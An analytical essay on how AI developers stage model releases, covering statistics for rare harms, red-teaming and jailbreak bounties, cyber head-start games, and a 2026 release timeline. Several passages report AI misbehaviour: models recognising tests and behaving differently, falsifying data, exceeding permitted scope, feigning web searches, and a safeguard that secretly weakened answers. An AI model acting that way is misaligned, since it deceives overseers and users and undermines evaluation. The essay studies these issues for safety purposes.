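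Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without an event, far more than any programme of vetted users could supply. Yet if a model has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 100 people a year. If the rate is one in a million conversations, and every user has one conversation a day, it causes harm 100 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by usage, and shows that the result depends on what counts as a failure. One model in that study wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its replies, which would be included in the estimate only if gibberish were defined as a failure.

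The same arithmetic applies to laboratory tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that tests of ordinary size are large enough to detect common harms. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. But a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in the widely used AdvBench set. Someone who initially thinks rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are equally likely should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44% after 520 clean results. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur calculates that this person should require about 9,200 clean results before release.

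Developers can sometimes learn more from a test by repeating it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a dangerous answer, even when a single try would usually produce a refusal. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as the researchers added prompts. From 900 prompts they could forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method improves on counting failures, though it assumes that later prompts resemble those tested.

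### Why the bound is often too low

The rule of three assumes that the results of different trials are independent. Suppose the 200 organisations buy their software from ten suppliers, with twenty customers each. If the model mishandles one supplier's software, all twenty of its customers may have an incident in the same week. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 200 organisations count as only about 69, and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 4.3%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate. If no incidents occur, the developer also can't estimate *ρ* from the results and has to assume a value.

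Organisations are a better unit to count than requests. Two hundred organisations could easily make three million requests, but those requests would be far from independent because they would come from the same few thousand employees doing the same kinds of work. Kaur gives an example of how the unit being counted can become unclear. Anthropic tried 328 prompts on its model Claude 2, five times each, and reported that four of the prompts (1.2%) had produced a response more harmful than a refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although users receive responses.

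Harm may also go unnoticed. A bank might discover a theft of customer records a year after it happened, when the limited release is over. When a medical trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the 200 organisations notice and report only half their incidents, the bound doubles to 3%, and if they notice and report only a tenth, it rises to 15%.

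The rule also bounds only how often harm occurs, not how severe it is. Suppose that each year the model saves each organisation $100,000 but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 billion disaster there. The 200 organisations save $20 million in total, while the expected damage is $400 million. A year's trial has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, so it will probably look like a success. Its 18% chance of detecting the danger is well below the 29% that made a trial worthwhile in the earlier example.

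Finally, the developer may change the model during the trial. If it replaces the model or loosens a safeguard after five months, the results from those months describe a different system. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a failure rate can change arbitrarily between tests, past results contain no information about the next one. Most updates are less drastic, and correcting a spelling in a menu need not restart the count. But the developer should decide before the trial which changes would restart it.

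### Early users are unlike later ones

The developer adds to these problems by picking early users whom it expects to behave better than the public. A bank with a security team and a contract to lose has little reason to ask a model how to break into a hospital's network. If 200 such organisations go six months without misusing the model, the developer has learned that its vetting works, but very little about its safeguards, because hardly anybody tried to get past them. The next group of users will include people whom the vetting kept out.

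More data from the same users will not solve this. As Kaur notes, a trial without failures on one mix of uses sets no upper limit on the harm from another mix unless something connects the two. Li and colleagues show that to connect them, the developer must know how common each kind of task is in the trial and in later use, and the trial must include every kind of task that people will bring later. The developer can then weight failures by how much more common each task will become. If questions about medicines make up 2% of the trial and will make up 10% of later use, a failure on one of them counts five times. Weighting cannot account for attacks on hospitals if nobody in the trial tries to use the model for one.

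A developer could make its early users more typical by using a lottery to admit some ordinary applicants before it opens access to everyone. Ten thousand people drawn from a million applicants would give a fair picture of everyday use, including mistakes that banks' security teams wouldn't make. But this sample would reveal little about serious misuse. If ten of the million applicants intend serious harm, the lottery has about a 90% chance of picking none of them.

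| Group | What its use can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Whether the model exceeds its permissions in the company's own work | How people who know little about AI will use it |
| Vetted organisations | Whether the benefits are real, and whether people keep checking its answers | Whether the safeguards stop misuse |
| Applicants chosen by lottery | How often everyday errors and misunderstandings occur | Rare harms and determined attackers |
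| Paid attackers | Whether skilled people can defeat the safeguards with a given budget | How many people will try |
| The public | How often misuse occurs, and which rare harms exist | What would have happened without the model |

### What attackers can show

Before general access, evidence about misuse has to come mainly from people who try to cause it, as in the tests of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One good attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine tests. For example, a team of attackers might defeat weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguards are weak fall to a ninth of what they were, so a 50% chance becomes 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 results with no harm from a fixed set of prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm rate is one in 1,000 or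 one in 2,000.

Kaur invented those percentages, so a developer would have to measure its own. It could ask the team to attack one model whose safeguards it knows to be weak and another whose safeguards it has good reason to trust. Kaur finds that laboratories often build weak models for comparison but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much evidence a failed attack provides. If the team defeats 90% of weak safeguards but also 85% of strong ones, a failed attack reduces the odds of weak safeguards by only a third.

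A campaign also counts as one trial even if the team sends a hundred requests, because each request builds on the answer to the last. A second trial needs another team that starts from the beginning. Two teams that learned the same methods may miss the same problems, so the developer should choose people with different backgrounds. It should also lift the commercial version's usage limits for them. Charnock and colleagues note that such limits can leave evaluators with too few results for statistical significance.

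In a trial, even excellent attackers work for only a few weeks, while the public has years. A jailbreak that one person finds can also reach thousands of others in a day, so misuse after general release may jump from nothing to a great deal, skipping the low rates that a trial measures well.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of tests is that models can often tell them apart from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and decide which were tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

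Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test in their reasoning refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning a test has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. The Anthropic experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers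 intervened, although such an intervention may also change other things about the model.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find out whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that internal activity in all six open-weight models they studied distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely to lead to a remark about testing. Frontier models are much larger, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

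OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of the model. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

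A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in real use, which might explain some of Astra's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. That would be only limited reassurance, because a model can also mistake a real setting for a test. The institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted scope.

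Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer, and this happened 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce. Rare failures are harder to detect, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

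OpenAI ran a similar simulation for Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found no misbehaviour at the highest severity level. By the rule of three, the rate is below about one in 18,000 tasks with 95% confidence, provided that the tasks were independent and the monitor would have recognised such behaviour. Astra's reasoning contained references to a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, though a mixture of models had done the original work. Releasing the model to vetted users has an advantage here, because their work is real and contains fewer signs of a test.

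### What drug trials establish

Drug companies have long tested new drugs on successively larger groups. In phase I, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and see how the body handles it. In phase II, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, which gives the first good evidence of whether it works and reveals common side effects. In phase III, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in one to three thousand patients, and regulators rely heavily on the results when deciding whether to approve it. In phase IV, researchers follow patients after approval.

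Rare harms usually appear only in phase IV because, as the rule of three implies, earlier trials are too small to detect them reliably. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has an 86% chance of seeing no cases. If a million people then take the drug, about 50 of them will have liver failure. Earlier phases may also leave out the people at most risk. Thalidomide seemed remarkably safe for the adults who took it as a sedative around 1960, but it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it for nausea. Testing it on more patients who weren't pregnant would not have revealed this. Similarly, releasing a model to more honest banks would not reveal what a criminal can do with it.

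Reports from the public do not give a reliable rate either, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators therefore advise companies to use the rule of three when they state the frequency of a side effect that appeared only after approval, which can make the side effect seem more common than it is. An AI developer that hosts its model is better placed to estimate a rate, because it knows how many people use the model and can examine a random sample of conversations in addition to complaints.

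### Looking at the results more than once

Researchers often check a drug trial's results before it ends, since it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo once the drug has clearly worked. But each check is another chance of a false positive. Suppose a hospital model makes no difference to the number of dosage errors. A single comparison at the usual 5% significance level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference. If the developer checks five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, that chance rises to about 14%. It is less than 25% because each check includes the data from the earlier ones.

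Sequential designs correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. Stuart Pocock's method requires a result at about the 1.6% level at each of five looks, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method requires very strong evidence at early looks and something close to the usual standard at the end. Their method seems better for a developer that is impatient to expand, because it makes it hard to declare success early. The developer can accept weaker evidence for pausing the trial when it sees signs of serious harm, as long as it considers the drawbacks of false alarms.

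These designs need a planned number of looks at the results, but a developer with a live dashboard may look every day. Li and colleagues' method allows any number of looks. After each session with a model, it gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. With 95% confidence, the true chance never exceeds the bound, so the developer can stop testing whenever the bound is low enough. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%, which is a much weaker assurance than most people would want before a public launch. When an AI system did most of the checking, people had to examine only about 900 sessions, but the total needed rose to about 8,900.

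Sequential methods account for repeated looks at one group of users, but not for differences between that group and the next. Medicine has this problem too, when doctors prescribe a drug to people older or sicker than those in the trial. But AI models also face adversaries, which drugs do not. If 3,000 patients take a drug without liver failure, that is decent evidence about the next 3,000 similar patients. It is weaker evidence about a model if 3,000 people use it without finding a jailbreak, because the next person may be looking for one and has to succeed only once before everyone else can copy the method.

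## How long defenders should have a model first

A limited release can be worthwhile even if it proves little about safety, because it gives participants time to prepare. This matters most for models that find software flaws. A company that supplies hospitals can use such a model to find and repair a flaw, while a criminal could use it to find the same flaw and break in. The head start is the time defenders have the model before attackers do.

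Defenders need a head start because fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. The supplier has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, publish it, and wait for hospitals to install it, which may mean switching machines off. An attacker only has to find the flaw and a way to exploit it. The patch also shows attackers what was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working from published patches to the core of Windows, produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes. The slowest of its eight demonstrations took about 5.7 hours.

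Software companies have long dealt with this by keeping a newly found flaw secret, usually for 90 days, while the supplier repairs it. Landolt and colleagues note that secrecy protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, are unlikely to find it before the patch is ready, and need a long time to turn a published patch into an attack. AI weakens all three conditions, so Landolt and colleagues ask how long a developer should make attackers wait for the AI model itself.

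### A race in weekly rounds

They treat the release as a game in which the developer moves first, and a defender and an attacker respond. It lasts 48 rounds of a week each:

1. The developer commits to a window of up to 48 weeks, or withholds the model from both sides throughout.
2. During the window, the defender has the new model and the attacker has the previous one. Afterwards, both have the new one.
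3. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to detect the flaw, then write, test and publish a patch. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an attack, or can work from the published patch. Publishing always succeeds, and the other steps succeed with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has.
4. Once the attacker is ready, it can attack every week. An attack does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch. The damage then falls to zero over the nine weeks, or 63 days, that a published patch takes to reach every machine.
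5. The developer's score is the defender's result minus 0.05 units for each week of delay.

Mythos Preview detects a flaw in 31% of attempts, so detection takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks. The averages below add up the steps for a single flaw. They use Claude Opus 4.6 as the previous model and exclude attacks that start from a patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the attack is ready | Weeks until the patch is published |
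|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both sides get Mythos Preview at the same time, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3, so the attacker's average lead doubles. If only the defender gets it, the defender usually publishes the patch at about the time the attack is ready or a little before, though by chance the attack is often ready first.

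The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides upgrade together from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score improves only from −13.79 to −13.22, a gain equivalent to about half a week of attacks on unpatched software. If the attacker stays with Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's score rises to −9.47.

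With two flaws, the defender's best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this window cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's score by 3.48, with a delay penalty of 1.2. Landolt and colleagues also ran 150 simulations with a single flaw, varying the success rates each time. Early access was best in 95% of them, and the median window was 12 weeks. For the smaller improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, early access was best in 80% of simulations.

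### How far to trust the 168 days

Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each persona read the same test results and estimated how often each model would succeed at each step. Personas that run on one model can easily share a mistake, so the spread of their answers probably understates the uncertainty. The 95% figure depends on that spread. It shows that early access is nearly always best if the game represents the world fairly, which is a much weaker claim than a 95% chance that early access was best for Mythos Preview.

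The game also includes at most three flaws, because the calculation grows too quickly with more. Going from one flaw to two doubles the best window from 12 weeks to 24, partly because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time. Real defenders face thousands of flaws but also have thousands of engineers, so nobody can extrapolate from these results to a realistic window.

Nobody has measured the harm from delay either. At 0.05 units a week, a 20-week delay does as much harm as one week of attacks on unpatched software. If the harm were above about 0.145 units a week, a 24-week window would be worse than releasing to everyone at once, although a shorter one might still be better. Landolt and colleagues accept that their calibration supports a strategy more than a precise number of days.

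Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards, 63 days later. That is far less than 168 days and at the bottom of the 63-to-105-day range that covers most of the one-flaw simulations. At the game's rate, a supplier that published its patch on the day of the announcement would have just finished getting it onto every machine when Fable 5 was released. A supplier that took the average ten weeks to produce a patch would not have published it yet.

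Some defenders had early access for longer than others. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the early-access programme for defenders, reports that many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. But about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, joined only on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will likely need such tools.

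Still, 63 days may have been long enough. In the game, the new model has no safeguards, so attackers get all its abilities as soon as the window closes. The gap between the two sides' abilities protects the defender, and safeguards that stop attackers can preserve some of that gap after general release. Anthropic has also reserved fuller cyber abilities for verified defenders. If these measures work, they protect defenders as a longer window would, without making everyone else wait.

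### Rivals, leaks and slow repairs

The game has no rival developer, but Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. In later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a newer version of Mythos Preview completed that simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Only Mythos Preview completed a second, harder simulation. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave vetted defenders a less restricted one, so the release shortened defenders' head start only to the extent that attackers could get past those safeguards.

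A leak can end defenders' head start before anyone notices. An unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview from its release, with help from a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that the group had not used it for cyberattacks. A group that intended to attack would have had the model throughout the period meant to give defenders a head start.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds these other routes to the problem. A head start is exclusive only if defenders finish deploying their repairs before attackers find an adequate substitute and before the public release. Suppose that deployment takes 1/*μ* weeks on average, that attackers take 1/*λ* weeks on average to find a substitute, and that the chance of each happening in a given week stays constant. The probability that a window of *τ* weeks succeeds is then:

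*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The game's figures imply that a patch takes about ten weeks to produce and nine more to install everywhere, roughly 20 in total. The waits below for a substitute are only illustrations.

| Average time to deploy repairs | Average wait for a substitute | Success with a 9-week window | Success with a 24-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 52 weeks | 33% | 59% |
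| 20 weeks | 26 weeks | 31% | 50% |
| 10 weeks | 52 weeks | 55% | 79% |

With a nine-week window, halving the repair time helps defenders almost as much as extending the window to 24 weeks, without making the public wait longer. In Landolt and colleagues' game, too, the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch affect the result more than any of the attacker's abilities do. A developer should therefore consider paying for testers and engineers before it extends a window.

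Commey also points out that withholding a model can delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A state agency may steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while volunteers who maintain free software can do neither. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After a year, 61% of those attackers would have one, but only 50% of the defenders. These rates are assumptions. They support admitting small defenders early but not releasing the model to everyone, because amateur criminals have hardly any substitutes and would gain the most.

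### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing shows how long repairs take. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

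The serious flaws that were patched took two weeks on average. That average leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it can make patching look faster than it is. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for open-source software, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
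| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the one above, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. The count covers other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and users may not have installed all of those patches. Many reports were recent, so some of the delay is normal. But 2 November was 209 days after the launch, so a 168-day window would also have ended with most known flaws unpatched.

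The danger is smaller than the number of possible flaws suggests. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings about five months into the project (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. So it would make little sense to delay general access until all 37,966 possible flaws are fixed. A better condition might be that 90% of the machines exposed to the internet have the patches for the ten most dangerous flaws.

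Large companies did better than volunteers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. Relative to those without access, the American organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their own software. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, from 1.4%.

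That result is encouraging but easy to overstate. The share of flaws exploited fell by more than half because the firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. Mosk could not observe whether attacks would have risen without early access, whether customers installed the patches, or what a longer window would have done.

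Early access also helped some firms that did not have it. Software companies pay outside researchers for each flaw they find, and these researchers had to compete with Mythos Preview to find flaws in the participating firms' code. Researchers who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

### When attackers can download the same abilities

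Open-weight models limit how long most head starts can last, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warned that this result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

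If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a similar model from October or November 2026. A 168-day window would have ended on 22 September, only a few weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies told organisations they had only months to prepare. A developer that plans a window longer than the lag is relying on attackers not to use similar models that they can already download.

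The lag also makes it urgent to deliver patches. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. A supplier in this position could do more for its users by delivering fixes as soon as it publishes them than by getting another month of early access to a model.

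### When replacement takes years

Some flaws cannot be patched quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the methods themselves are flawed, fixing a single program will not solve the problem. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to newer American standards that rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

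These standards already exist, but organisations have to find and replace the old cryptography wherever they use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected this to take several years for their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Officials in the United States and Britain have set a goal of completing the wider change by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. That is about four years away, roughly seven times the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity.

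No plausible head start lasts that long, and for some secrets even four years would not be enough. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Replacing a hospital's encryption in 2028 will not protect patient records that somebody copied in 2026.

The two companies are instead withholding their methods and detailed findings, and strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. This is more practical than withholding whole models for four years, because customers can still use the models for everything else. It will not stop another laboratory from making the same discovery, so its main value is giving organisations time to begin the replacement.

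### Whether this carries over to biology

A developer might hope to use the same approach for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, giving it to vaccine researchers a few months before the public. Commey cites two relevant tests from Shevlane and Dafoe: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix.

The gap between open-weight and leading closed models may not be very different in biology than in cybersecurity. An evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends. This evidence is thin, and AISI cautions against applying its cybersecurity results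 to other abilities.

The second test is much harder to pass. A software supplier can copy a patch to a million machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs clinical trials, factories have to make every dose, and people have to agree to take it. Finding a software flaw also shows defenders what to repair, whereas describing a more dangerous virus does not make anyone less vulnerable to it. Early access could still help vaccine researchers, but a few months of it would not make it safe to give everyone access to the dangerous functions.

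A head start could work for the few biological defences that people can update quickly. For example, companies that make DNA to order could add newly recognised dangerous sequences to the lists they check orders against, perhaps within weeks. For most other biological dangers, the developer would have to restrict the model's dangerous functions for as long as people remain vulnerable, and even that restriction could become ineffective if someone else released an open-weight model with the same functions.

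## How four releases of 2026 were staged

Anyone judging a staged release needs to know who got access, what the developer had to show first, what it published, and what changed before more people got the model. Four releases of 2026 differ greatly in how much of this is public. Anthropic's release of its Mythos models has the fullest public record, partly because the US government interrupted it. The others are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

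| Date in 2026 | What happened to Anthropic's models | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded the programme for defenders | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricted both new models | No customers |
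| 26 June | The government allowed a partial return | Mythos 5: more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public worldwide |

### The first 200 organisations

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. Anthropic said in June that in April it had hoped to eventually offer similar abilities to all its customers, once it had developed safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. This outlines a condition for expanding access, but it leaves out how much misuse the safeguards could let through, who would test them, and for how long.

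The organisations that joined on 2 June came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic did not list these in its announcement or mention the unauthorised group that had reportedly used Mythos Preview since April, so readers could not tell whether it had tightened its vetting in response.

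By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which was a good reason to admit more defenders. But the partners had no reason to attack the safeguards for the public, so their findings were not evidence about those safeguards.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them, describes how Fable 5 blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. When the probe flags a conversation, a classifier, which is a separate AI model trained to recognise misuse, checks it too. The two results together determine whether the request is blocked. If it is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user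 sees a notice. Companies that use Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for Opus to take over.

Other classifiers cover most biology and chemistry questions, and also cover attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

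Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. At launch, it reported that they rerouted at least one request in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes users whose work has nothing to do with security, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifiers affect people who work in the field. In one test of whether the model could attack the software inside the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns.

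Anthropic's formal rules did not determine how strict to be about cybersecurity. Under its compliance framework, Mythos 5 fell into the lower of two risk tiers because it could not carry out whole operations on its own using new methods of attack. The company added the safeguards anyway. This was prudent, but it meant that no published threshold determined when the safeguards were good enough.

The judgment was closer in biology. Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the scarce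 experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about how a model changes its assessment of risk.

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards weakened its help with some AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". About two days later, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that users would know when it had blocked or rerouted their request. Critics objected to the secrecy, a problem that measuring the safeguard's accuracy would not have revealed. A panel of researchers consulted before the launch could easily have raised it.

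### What the attackers found

Before the release, Anthropic paid people to attack the safeguards and gave outside testers access. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
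| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| The UK's AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on a flaw in Firefox |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours | No success |
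| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the bounty's 1,000 hours, which Anthropic cited in its launch announcement, are weaker evidence than they sound. Participants attacked a different model with similar safeguards. They made 100,000 attempts, an average of one every 36 seconds, so most can't have been the patient work of a serious attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that participants also could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them.

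AISI's result deserves more weight because skilled people attacked the final safeguards on the model itself. They got answers to single questions within hours. They could not reliably complete a long attack in the time they had, but they were still changing their method to try to do so when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its testing window was compressed and that the hours its testers needed should not be treated as a measure of the safeguards' strength. On this evidence, Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier Claude models, but it was unknown whether it could resist a determined team for another week.

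### What changed between 2 June and 9 June

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

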